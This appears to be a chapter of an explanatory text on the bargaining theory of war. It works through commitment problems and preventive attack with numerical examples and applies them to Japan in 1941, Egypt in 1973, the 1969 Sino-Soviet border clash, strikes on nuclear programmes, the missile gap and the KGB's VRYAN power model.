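Suppose A is declining and B is rising. They divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and each values a payoff one period later at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. Receiving the whole prize for ever is therefore worth

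1 + δ + δ² + … = 1 / (1 − δ)

If the two states fight, the winner keeps the prize forever and the loser gets nothing. War reduces state A's payoff by c. A's chance of winning is p₁ now, but it will drop to p₂ in the next period and stay there.

If A fights now, it can expect p₁ / (1 − δ) − c. If it waits, the most B can offer it in the first period is the whole prize, which is worth 1. After the power shift, B concedes only enough to stop A from fighting. That amount is p₂ / (1 − δ) − c, or zero if this is negative, because B cannot leave A with less than nothing. Leaving that limit aside for now, A fights immediately if

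p₁ / (1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ [p₂ / (1 − δ) − c]

Suppose δ is 0.9, so that holding the prize forever is worth 10, and suppose p₁ is 0.6 and c is 2. Fighting now is worth 6 − 2 = 4 to A, and waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (10p₂ − 2), or 9p₂ − 0.8. A fights if p₂ is below 4.8 / 9, which is about 0.53. A fall of only about seven percentage points can therefore cause a preventive attack, even though A would still be slightly more likely than B to win a war after the fall.

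This attack is wasteful for both sides. Suppose p₂ is 0.50 and war also costs B 2. If they fight now, A can expect 4 and B 2. A permanent even split would give each of them 5, so B would gladly promise one. But after the shift, war is worth only 3 to A, so B can keep the peace by giving A only 0.3 of the prize in each period. A foresees this and attacks while it is stronger. As Fearon stresses, A attacks because of the peace terms it would later have to accept, and it need not fear a later invasion to do so.

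Higher costs can remove the danger completely. If c is more than 5, fighting now is worth less than 1 to A. By waiting, A can get 1 in the first period and never less than zero afterwards, so war would not be worthwhile even if the shift left A with no chance of winning. If B can impose costs that high, it can grow as fast as it likes without giving A a reason to attack.

### What the result depends on

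The 0.53 threshold depends heavily on B's ability to dictate terms after the shift. If the two sides instead split the savings from avoiding war equally, A would receive 2 more than its war value and would fight only if p₂ fell below about 0.33. The assumption that victory lasts for ever also makes war more attractive. If B could recover within a few years, A would gain much less from defeating it.

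The speed of the change also matters. At the original values, a sudden fall in A's chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.50 leads to war. If the same fall happens over five periods, at 0.02 a period, B can compensate A at each step and peace holds. Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power are the common mechanism behind several kinds of commitment problem. One kind arises when conceding something, such as high ground or a fortified border, makes the rival stronger, because the rival can then use that strength to demand more.

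A second kind leads to pre-emptive attack. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.25 if B does, and war costs each side 0.20. A needs at least 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55 of the prize to hold back. B has the same advantage from striking first and also needs 0.55, so no division can stop both from attacking. This happens whenever the benefit of going first (here 0.50) exceeds the combined cost of war (0.40). Fearon doubts that such a large first-strike advantage has often been the whole cause of a war. Leaders in 1914 had extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had already lived at peace with the same military technology. He thinks it more likely that a smaller advantage makes other problems worse by leaving less room for a deal.

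The rising state can sometimes escape the commitment problem by giving up part of its future strength. Fearon interprets the old practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, as an example of this. It works only if the rising state can share or limit the source of its new strength.

### Testing the commitment problem in a laboratory

Historical data are a poor test of this theory because researchers can't easily measure how much leaders care about the future. *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem* (Reed, Clark and colleagues, 2016) instead used a laboratory experiment that assigned the relevant conditions at random. Any difference in bargaining should then come from the commitment problem and not from an old quarrel between two particular states.

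In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley tested Fearon's model in 2009 with 72 students, half in each of two treatments. In each pair, one player proposed how to divide a prize and the other accepted or rejected the offer. If the responder rejected it, each player paid 0.2 of one round's prize and a computer ran a lottery for the whole prize. The winner took the prize in that round and every later one. The responder had a 0.7 chance of winning the lottery in the first round, but only 0.3 from the second round onwards.

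The probability that the game would continue after each round, which plays the role of δ, was 0.7 in one treatment and 0.3 in the other. At 0.7, rejecting the first offer was worth about 2.13 to the responder and accepting it was worth at most 1.56, so the model predicts that responders will reject every offer. At 0.3, rejection was worth 0.80 and the most generous offer was worth about 1.07, so the two players should reach a deal.

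Each player faced 11 opponents, and then the whole experiment was repeated. The table shows how often responders rejected first-round offers.

| First-round offers | Game likely to continue (0.7) | Game unlikely to continue (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first repetition | 54% | 55% |
| All offers, second repetition | 63% | 51% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, first repetition | 43% | 24% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, second repetition | 61% | 35% |

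Across all offers, the treatments made almost no difference at first. A gap appeared only as the students gained experience, and the evidence for it in the second repetition is fairly weak (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test). For generous offers (0.7 or more), where the model predicts the largest difference, there was already a clear gap in the first repetition. It widened in the second, where the evidence is much stronger than for all offers (p < 0.01). Tingley also mentions a working paper by McBride and Skaperdas that used a different model and found the same pattern, with more conflict when players had more reason to care about the future. This is the opposite of the usual lesson from repeated games, in which the prospect of meeting again encourages cooperation.

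The experiment supports the direction of the theory better than its exact predictions. Players should have avoided conflict completely in the low-probability treatment, yet responders rejected about half of all first offers. Some of those offers were too low. They averaged 0.63 in the second repetition, below the model's prediction of 0.73. But responders also rejected 35% of the offers of 0.7 or more, so they weren't just calculating expected payoffs.

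Students are a reasonable stand-in for leaders on the narrow question of whether people can recognise a commitment problem and respond to it. There is no obvious reason why leaders would react to the future in the opposite way. Tingley suggests that people with experience of shifting power might reach the predicted behaviour sooner, but he leaves open whether his results generalise. The rate of conflict in the experiment is very weak evidence of how often states fight. The students played for around $20, and the experimenter told them exactly how their odds would change and gave them 22 attempts to learn from their mistakes. Leaders have to guess the size of a power shift and don't get that many attempts.

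### Objections to the bargaining model

Fearon's basic model assumes that keeping the peace costs nothing, but real states have to keep paying for the forces that deter their rivals. Powell shows that this spending can make war attractive even if the power gap is stable and both sides know it. Suppose two equal states split a prize worth 1 a period, each spends 0.25 a period on arms, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Peace is then worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 to each of them. If each side loses 2 by fighting and the winner can disarm afterwards, war is worth 5 − 2 = 3, so both prefer it. If each spends only 0.15 a period on arms, peace is worth 3.5 and they do not fight. A known, stable gap therefore guarantees a bargain that both states prefer to war only if the spending needed to keep the peace is low enough.

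Another objection is that some stakes cannot be divided. The immediate dispute before the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and the throne could not be shared. Fearon replies that states can usually compensate the loser with money or concessions on another issue. They could also draw lots, as mafia families have reportedly done to allocate construction contracts.

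Suppose two equally strong states want a throne that they cannot share. The throne is worth 100 to each, and war would do 20 worth of damage to each. Tossing a coin for it is worth 50 to each on average, while war is worth only 30. But the loser of the toss may fight anyway, since war still offers it 30 and accepting the result offers it nothing. Powell therefore concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. His logic is right, but a government that regards a holy site or its own survival as beyond compromise may never consider a coin toss.

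The commitment problem also has difficulty explaining how wars end. In a later work, *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, Fearon notes that long conflicts often end in negotiated settlements. If neither side could trust the other to keep an agreement, it is hard to see why they eventually signed one. The war must have made promises more believable or further fighting less attractive, but a model in which the first war settles everything cannot explain how.

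The broadest objection is that leaders may not calculate like this. They may be overconfident or angry, or may not personally suffer from the wars they start. Fearon accepts that such motives are important and deliberately leaves them out. His model can still show how far a leader's private interests must differ from the state's before no deal is possible. In the $100 example, if A's leader bears none of the $20 cost of war, the range of possible deals shrinks from $40 to $20. If the war would also help him stay in power, and this is worth more than $20 to him, there is no division that both he and B would prefer to fighting.

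## When do states attack stronger rivals, or strike to stop a weaker one from growing?

Some weaker states have attacked stronger rivals, even though in the bargaining model a state that knows it is weaker accepts a poor deal to avoid a war it would probably lose. In his 1994 book *Asymmetric Conflicts*, the political scientist T. V. Paul examined six such cases, including Japan's attack on the United States in 1941, Egypt's on Israel in 1973 and Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982. He argued that weaker states are more willing to attack when they have a plan for a quick and limited gain, a temporary advantage in offensive weapons, the support of a great power, or leaders whose hold on power is insecure. A state can meet all of these conditions without expecting to win a full war.

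### Japan in 1941

The United States had about ten times Japan's industrial capacity when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) traces the decision to Japanese pride and the threat of economic destruction from American sanctions. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and imported 90% of its oil, at least three-quarters of it from the United States. When Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. He meant to let some oil through, because he thought a complete embargo would drive Japan to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. But hardliners in his administration refused every Japanese request for a licence to buy oil, and he did not overrule them. To regain access to American oil, Japan would have had to leave both Indochina and China.

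Japan's leaders compared their chances of winning now with their chances later. In September the head of the planning board told them that fuel stocks would run out by the following summer, even with strict rationing. Prime Minister Tojo warned in November that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing. The navy expected its tonnage to fall steadily behind America's. The last column of the table shows how this would lower Japan's chance of winning, under the earlier simplification that a state's chance equals its share of the two rivals' combined strength.

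| Year | Japanese naval tonnage as a share of American | Implied Japanese chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 70% | 0.41 |
| 1942 | 65% | 0.39 |
| 1943 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 1944 | 30% | 0.23 |

Calculated from industrial capacity instead of tonnage, Japan's chance in 1941 would be only 0.09. Tonnage is a better guide to a short naval war, and industrial capacity to a long one. Japan's position in the Pacific was even better than in the tonnage comparison, since it had ten aircraft carriers there to America's three.

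Japan's leaders expected a long war with the United States. A paper for their conference on 6 September predicted a "war of endurance" and called an American surrender almost impossible. They hoped to conquer South-East Asia quickly, fortify the islands around it and inflict such heavy losses that the American public would want a settlement. Admiral Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet, had said he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence beyond that. This is an awkward case for Mearsheimer's theory that the prospect of a long war of attrition usually deters states from attacking, because Japan planned quick conquests but had no plan to defeat the United States quickly.

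The attack threshold offers a better explanation. In the earlier example, an all-out attack was worth −10 to a weak state with a 0.2 chance of winning, so such a state attacks only if it values peace at less than −10. That means it must consider giving in worse than the terms it would get after a defeat, leaving aside the damage of the war itself. Admiral Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, made a similar argument in September, saying that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, and that surrender without a struggle would ruin it spiritually as well.

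American attempts to deter Japan also made its position look more urgent. Roosevelt kept the fleet at Pearl Harbor to discourage a Japanese advance, but Yamamoto remarked that Japan could reach the fleet there if the fleet could reach Japan. The embargo made peace less valuable to Japan but did not stop it from attacking while it still had oil.

Record criticises Roosevelt for never clearly threatening war over South-East Asia. A clearer threat would probably have made little difference, because Japan's leaders had already concluded that an advance on British and Dutch territory would bring the United States into the war. They had approved preparations for war with Britain and America on 2 July, before the embargo. The embargo made the decision more urgent, but Japan already wanted to expand southwards.

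### Egypt in 1973

Egypt's plan in 1973 depended much less on wearing down a stronger enemy. Israel had occupied the Sinai Peninsula since 1967, and Egyptian commanders knew they could not retake all of it by force. Their chief of staff, Saad el-Shazly, thought the air force was too weak to protect an army advancing across the desert, so he planned to cross the Suez Canal, take a strip roughly ten kilometres deep and hold it under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles. President Sadat wanted to break a diplomatic deadlock, and even a small foothold could help.

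Egypt's crossing of the Suez Canal on 6 October succeeded. Eight days later, under pressure to help its ally Syria, Egypt sent its tanks beyond the cover of its air-defence missiles and lost more than 200 of them. Israeli forces then crossed the canal in the other direction and surrounded an Egyptian army before the fighting stopped. Mearsheimer's warning that limited wars tend to escalate proved correct in this case.

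Even so, Egypt recovered the Sinai under its 1979 peace treaty with Israel. The war was not the only reason, but it improved Sadat's bargaining position without a military victory. Israel's overall superiority could not deter him unless it made the limited operation look likely to fail or too damaging to attempt.

### China and the Soviet Union in 1969

On 2 March 1969, about 300 Chinese soldiers who had hidden overnight on Zhenbao, a small uninhabited island in the Ussuri River, ambushed Soviet border guards. China had around 59 divisions near the border to the Soviet Union's 27 to 34, but the Soviet forces had far more tanks, aircraft and artillery. China had had nuclear weapons for less than five years, and American intelligence estimated that it had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, which a capable enemy could have destroyed on the ground.

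Gerson (2010) argues in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* that Mao attacked to deter the Soviet Union. Moscow had roughly doubled its divisions along the border since 1965. In 1968 it had invaded Czechoslovakia and claimed a right to intervene in other socialist countries, and China's leaders feared they might be next. They wanted to show that China would fight back if bullied. Soviet superiority was therefore part of the reason for the attack.

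The Chinese commanders tried to limit the risk. They chose an island that was close to their own bank and that Soviet negotiators had been ready to concede in 1964, and they told their troops to fight quickly and withdraw. Gerson finds that China's nuclear weapons had little apparent influence on Mao's decision to attack.

The ambush failed as a deterrent. Soviet leaders saw it as aggression, and on 15 March their forces fought a much larger battle for the island, firing about 10,000 artillery rounds. Moscow then combined offers of talks with hints of nuclear attack. China ignored the hints in March, when they appeared in newspapers and radio broadcasts. But over the summer Soviet officials began asking foreign governments and communist parties how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. One Soviet diplomat asked a State Department official over lunch in Washington. Documents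 collected by the National Security Archive (2001) show that some American officials thought such an attack was possible.

On 27 August the director of the CIA told reporters about the Soviet enquiries. China began preparing to evacuate its cities the same day, and on 11 September the two premiers met at Beijing airport. Gerson calls this a rare success for nuclear compellence, the use of nuclear threats to make a rival do something it would otherwise refuse. The threats made China negotiate, but it kept its nuclear weapons.

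Moscow made the threats to end a border dispute, but they also raised the risk of an accidental nuclear war because they frightened China's leaders more than Moscow probably intended. The leaders began to suspect that the talks were a cover for a surprise attack. In October Mao and other leaders left Beijing, and on the 18th China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history.

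### Windows that open and close

Japan in 1941 is also an example of what the political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls windows. In *Causes of War* (1999), he defines a window of opportunity as a fading chance to attack from a strong position, and a window of vulnerability as a growing weakness in a state's own defences. The two often occur together, as they did for Japan, whose navy was unusually strong in 1941 but expected to be badly outmatched by 1944.

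Van Evera argues that such windows also give states a reason to hurry diplomacy. On 1 November 1941 Japan's leaders gave their negotiators until the end of the month, because with every week of talks Japan used up more of its oil and the United States had more time to arm.

A stronger state faces the same pressure if a weaker rival is building something that will later protect it, such as a nuclear bomb. Until the bomb is ready, the stronger state may be able to attack with fairly small losses. Afterwards, attacking may be too dangerous, and the rival cannot guarantee that it won't exploit its new position, which is the commitment problem. Yet Bélanger (2018) points out that the United States has seldom responded to proliferation with preventive attacks. Few power shifts are larger than a rival getting the bomb, so one would expect many attacks on nuclear programmes if windows were enough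 to cause war.

### When states attack nuclear programmes

The table lists the main cases up to 2007 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another state's nuclear facilities before the target had a usable bomb. It also includes a 1967 case against Israel. The cases come from Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

| Period | State considering force | Target | Result |
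|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain and its allies | German-controlled plant in Norway | Repeated attacks |
| Early 1960s | United States | China | No attack |
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel | No attack |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | South Africa | No attack |
| 1980 | Iran | Iraq | Minor damage to a reactor |
| 1981 | Israel | Iraq | Destruction of the same reactor |
| 1982–87 | India | Pakistan | No attack |
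| 1984 onwards | Iraq | Iran | Repeated attacks during their war |
| 1991–98 | United States, joined by Britain in 1998 | Iraq | Attacks on several sites |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea | No attack; a diplomatic deal |
| 2007 | Israel | Syria | Heavy damage to a reactor |

Many of the attacks on nuclear programmes took place during wars that had started for other reasons. Israel's strikes in 1981 and 2007 are the clearest examples of a state attacking the programme of a country it was not already fighting.

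In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) examined when states attacked, or considered attacking, other states' nuclear programs between 1941 and 2000. They found that states were more likely to do so when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive once it had them. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. In his later survey, Fuhrmann attributes the fear of what a rival would do with nuclear weapons mainly to a history of violent conflict between the two states and to the target being highly authoritarian.

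The history of conflict is the more convincing of the two explanations. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, and Fuhrmann thinks one reason was that the two countries had never fought a major war. Every country without nuclear weapons whose facilities were attacked was undemocratic, even though democracies such as Australia and France also explored or built the bomb. But few of those democracies had enemies as hostile as Iraq's. Egypt considered striking Israel and Pakistan considered striking India, so democracy doesn't reliably stop a rival from considering an attack. A decade later, Fox and colleagues repeated the calculations of Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) and got the same estimate for violent conflict. This confirms the arithmetic but cannot show whether the original study included the right cases.

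The finding about retaliation and condemnation is harder to accept, because these risks clearly mattered in some decisions. India held back from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant partly because its officials feared condemnation. In 2007 President Bush judged that destroying Syria's reactor would be militarily easy but would cause a severe backlash, and he declined Israel's request. Part of the explanation may be that the statistical study groups strikes that states seriously considered with those they carried out. Fear of a rival could lead a state to consider a strike, and the likely retaliation and condemnation could then determine whether it attacks.

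A simple formula shows how these considerations combine. Let q be the chance that a strike works, d the number of years by which a successful strike delays the bomb, T the value to the attacker of each year of delay, and C the cost of attacking. A strike is worthwhile if

q × d × T > C

Suppose a successful strike would delay a rival's nuclear bomb by three years. The attacker values each year of delay at 10 and expects to lose 25 by attacking. If the programme depends on one site and the attacker has a 0.9 chance of destroying it, the expected benefit is 0.9 × 3 × 10 = 27, so it attacks. If the attacker has to destroy six sites, each with an independent 0.9 chance, its chance of success is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The expected benefit falls to about 16, so the attacker holds back, even though its fear of the rival and its military superiority are unchanged.

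### Why the United States did not strike China

President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. His officials discussed destroying key plants with Taiwanese saboteurs or even tactical nuclear weapons. They also approached Moscow about a strike, without success. The United States was far stronger than China and had fought it in Korea a decade earlier, so two of the usual conditions for an attack were present.

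But American officials expected an attack on China's nuclear program to have serious consequences and only a temporary benefit. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the military balance enough to justify a risky attack. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than start an unprovoked war to stop it. China first tested one the following month.

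In the formula's terms, Johnson's advisers thought T and d were too small to justify C. The decision not to strike looks sensible in hindsight, since China never used its bomb and the Soviet Union became China's more urgent enemy. But the advisers could not have known either fact, and a government that expected the new nuclear power to attack might have decided to strike with the same information about the power gap.

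### Did the strikes on Iraq and Iran work?

On 7 June 1981, by contrast, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq had joined in wars against Israel, and Prime Minister Begin said that without the strike, Saddam Hussein would have built several nuclear bombs and caused another Holocaust. Iraq's nuclear programme also had a single main target, so a strike was likely to succeed.

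Destroying the Osiraq reactor may not have delayed an Iraqi bomb. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, argues that the reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium for weapons and that Iraq would probably have lost its fuel supply if it had tried. He also thinks the attack may have made Saddam more determined to get a bomb. The Belfer Center at Harvard similarly warns that an attack can drive a programme underground while outsiders believe they have solved the problem. If Reiter is right, d was small or even negative, and Israel took the risks of attacking but gained little or no time.

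Iran spread its nuclear programme over several sites, some of them deep underground. Well before the attacks of 2025, an article in Good Authority, a political science publication, argued that this made a strike less likely to succeed than in Iraq or Syria. Israel attacked anyway on 13 June 2025. Nine days later the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran fitted both of Fuhrmann's predictors because it had an authoritarian government and had recently exchanged missile fire with Israel.

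The June 2025 bombing badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants. An early US Defense Intelligence Agency assessment estimated that it set Iran's nuclear program back a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was one to two years. Neither estimate shows how long Iran would need if it kept its uranium and built a small secret plant. Before the war, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. At the end of 2025, international inspectors still could not verify what had happened to it. The attacks show that a much stronger state can quickly destroy large nuclear facilities, but they are weaker evidence that it can stop a determined rival from building a bomb.

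### The wars that did not happen

Paul's book is about weaker states that did attack, such as Japan and Egypt, so its cases cannot show how often power gaps deter. Suppose 100 weaker states would each attack a rival if the two were equally strong. If a wide gap stops 95 of them, there will be five wars, and if it stops only 50, there will be 50. Someone who studied only the wars would see deterrence fail every time in both scenarios, even though the gap deterred almost twice as many states in the first.

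This is a selection problem. Paul's cases can help explain why weaker states attack, but we cannot use them to estimate how often a gap deters such states. The cases are also likely to be unusual, because a state that attacks against poor odds probably has a strong grievance or an especially clever plan.

The best evidence that a gap in power deters attack comes from governments that seriously considered attacking and gave up the idea because of the rival's strength. Years of peace are weaker evidence, since most states at peace have no wish to attack each other. Fuhrmann's list is useful because it includes attacks that did not happen, but it misses the leaders a gap deters most effectively, who thought an attack so hopeless that they never asked for a plan.

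Even a well-documented decision not to attack can be hard to interpret. In 1969 China tried to deter a Soviet strike by threatening a long conventional war in which hundreds of millions of Chinese would fight. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet defector, later said that Soviet leaders were terrified of a mass invasion, that the defence minister wanted to use nuclear weapons against China, and that another senior officer warned this could lead to an endless war. Gerson finds no evidence that Soviet leaders seriously contemplated a nuclear strike and thinks Soviet threats were mainly meant to force China to negotiate, so Shevchenko's account may not show that China's threat prevented an attack.

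It is also unclear why Japan did not attack the United States in the 1930s, when the United States was already a far larger industrial power. The gap may have restrained Japan for a decade before Pearl Harbor, or Japan may have had little reason to attack while it could still buy American oil.

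## How do governments judge the gap, and how do they get it wrong?

Leaders deciding whether to attack have to rely on an estimate of the power gap. Analysts begin by counting the rival's forces, which is the easiest part but still hard if the rival hides its weapons. The analysts must then judge how well the weapons work, how good the troops and commanders are, and how hard they would fight. These conclusions pass through agencies and armed services that compete for money before reaching leaders who may already have a policy to defend.

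Small errors in estimating a rival's strength can compound into a large one. Suppose an army's strength is its number of units, multiplied by their average quality and by the share of them that will fight when ordered to. Analysts who overestimate each of these by 25% will overestimate the army's strength by about 95%, because 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 is about 1.95. Unrelated errors would often partly cancel out, but an analyst who fears the rival is likely to overestimate all three.

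In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that people fit new information to what they already believe. A government that thinks its rival is aggressive will tend to see a new factory as part of an arms build-up. Jervis also thought that leaders often assume a rival knows their intentions toward it are peaceful. If the rival arms anyway, they conclude that it must be planning to attack.

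Two governments can also disagree about what a known change in power means. William Wohlforth's *The Elusive Balance* (1993) describes how American and Soviet leaders drew different conclusions from the same shifts in power during the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev believed that his country's missiles entitled it to concessions over Berlin, while American leaders saw no reason to concede anything. They disagreed about how much political influence the missiles should bring, so more accurate figures would not have settled the matter.

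### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American analysts concluded that the Soviet missile programme had an extremely high priority and might already be a crash effort. The columnist Joseph Alsop published figures, repeated in *The Growing Missile Gap*, of 500 Soviet ICBMs to 30 American ones in 1960, and 1,500 to 130 in 1962. In 1959 the defense secretary, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

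The most important official forecast was a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment that the American intelligence agencies approved in February 1960. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, compares the estimate's forecasts with the number of ICBM launchers the Soviet Union actually deployed. The table's last column divides the joint forecast by the actual number.

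| Date | Actual number | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast | Joint forecast too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 | about 9 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 | 35 to 50 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 | about 7 to 9 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 | about 4 to 5 |

The error arose mainly because American analysts expected the Soviet Union to deploy the missile it was testing, the SS-6, in large numbers. The SS-6 was powerful but too cumbersome for that. Around 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to build only a few while they developed a smaller successor. The analysts did not know this, so they took the continued tests as evidence that a large deployment was coming. They based the low end of their forecast on the output of one factory and the high end on the output of two.

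There were signs that the forecasts were too high. By August 1959 the Soviet Union had carried out only 25 tests, though a panel of outside experts had expected 30 to 40. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace, but still thought it could produce 400 to 500 operational missiles by late 1962. In April 1960 an interagency group found only one operational ICBM site in the country, at the Tyuratam test range. More than a year later, the official estimate for mid-1961 was still 50 to 100 launchers.

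The armed services' forecasts also matched their interests. According to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), in 1960 the Army and Navy had forecast 50 Soviet launchers for mid-1961, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. The Air Force had the most to gain from a large Soviet force, because it ran America's bombers and land-based ICBMs. This doesn't prove that budgets drove the forecasts, because the Air Force's intelligence chief also believed that Moscow wanted decisive military superiority, while the other agencies thought it wanted a smaller force. British intelligence made more accurate ICBM forecasts from very similar evidence, so the analysts' assumptions mattered.

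A memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian shows that in early September 1961, estimates within the American government still ranged from "a few" Soviet launchers to 125. Later that month, after new evidence that included photographs, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) sharply revised the estimate to 10 to 25 launchers. That was still too high, but its forecast of 75 to 125 for mid-1963 proved correct. The Air Force dissented again, estimating that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and would have about 250 two years later.

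By then the supposed gap had influenced American politics and military spending. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on it in 1960, and in early 1961 he sped up production of missiles and missile submarines. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1967 that the United States would not have built such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. But he had told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap, and the build-up continued after the September estimate. The false estimates made the build-up easier to justify, but they cannot have been the only reason for it.

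Wohlstetter (1974) argued that American intelligence expected a missile gap for about three years but underestimated future Soviet deployments for far longer. Analysts may have overcorrected after exaggerating Soviet forces.

### How Khrushchev's bluff helped and then hurt him

Khrushchev encouraged the American error. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. He had good reason to exaggerate, as the bargaining model predicts. By 1961 the Soviet Union had an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most within range of NATO targets in Europe, but it relied mainly on bombers and submarines to threaten the United States.

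While Americans believed the Soviet Union had a large ICBM force, Khrushchev could claim equality with the United States and press for concessions over Berlin without paying for hundreds of clumsy missiles. The bluff brought him prestige and time to develop a better missile, but it didn't win the concessions. NATO governments stood together against the six-month ultimatum he issued over Berlin in November 1958, and he let it lapse.

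Khrushchev's bluff also gave the United States a reason to arm, while the Soviet Union lacked the protection that real weapons would have provided. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, announced that the American forces that survived a Soviet surprise attack would be at least as powerful as those the Soviet Union could use to launch it. The Soviet Union was now publicly behind, and probably further behind than it would have been if Khrushchev had never boasted.

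### A computer model of Soviet weakness

Twenty years later, Soviet officials worried about falling behind the United States. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), a secret report declassified in 2015, describes a computer model that the KGB developed in the 1970s to compare the two countries. The model was called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack".

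The model combined about 40,000 weighted pieces of military, economic and political data. It was reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. It set American power at 100 and scored Soviet power relative to that. The second column of the table converts the scores into ratios.

| Soviet score | American power relative to Soviet power | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
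| 70 | 1.4 times | Desirable safety margin |
| 60 | 1.7 times | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | 2.2 times | Soviet position in 1984, according to the model |
| 40 | 2.5 times | Critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

The KGB wanted to use the score to warn Soviet leaders when the United States might be tempted to attack. It assumed that an American government with decisive overall superiority might launch a surprise strike. It reportedly sent monthly reports based on the model to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body.

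VRYAN's critical score is very different from an ordinary attack threshold. Under the simple decision rule, a state attacks when its chance of winning is high enough, but a falling Soviet score meant a lower chance of winning. If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two rivals' combined power, a score of 45 gives the Soviet Union a 0.31 chance and a score of 40 gives it 0.29. Attacking at such poor odds would make sense only if Soviet leaders thought waiting was even worse, for example because they expected an American strike.

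According to the report, the Soviet Union would have launched a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of its score falling below 40. The government blacked out the source of this claim, so outsiders cannot judge how reliable it is. The Board also gives a milder version, in which the KGB and military leaders would have told the political leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The Board found no apparent link between the model and military operational plans, and no evidence that the Politburo had contingency plans based on the scores.

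VRYAN is the clearest known case of a government putting a number on a dangerous power gap. But a score of 40 would probably have led officials to raise the alarm, and there is little public evidence that it would have triggered an attack.

An overall score is also a poor measure of whether a nuclear first strike would work, because that depends on how many of the victim's weapons survive. The Board believed the model would have shown that if the Soviet Union were attacked by surprise, it could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war plans required. Those roughly 1,500 warheads would still have been enough to destroy every large American city.

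### Did Soviet leaders expect an attack in 1983?

The KGB was also looking for direct signs of an attack, in an operation usually called RYaN. In May 1981 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, told a KGB conference that the United States was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. The warning signs the KGB planned to watch for included unusually full car parks at government buildings, large blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. Some officers in London did not believe that an attack was coming but sent alarming reports to satisfy Moscow.

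From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO commanders rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. In 1984 American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later disagreed, saying that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) also concluded that the Soviet war scare was real, but its account of the Soviet reaction to the exercise relied on the published testimony of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain.

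The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues from Warsaw Pact archives and interviews that Soviet leaders never seriously considered NATO's 1983 exercise Able Archer a cover for an attack. East German officials knew its script in advance, and their spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to simulated nuclear use. When the Politburo met six days later, it discussed only domestic matters.

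Miles also shows that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. Officials were arguing about which warning signs to include, and they did not settle on a final list of 292 until 1986. This is hard to reconcile with the Board's account of monthly reports to the Politburo. The KGB may already have been scoring overall power while its system for detecting an imminent attack was unfinished.

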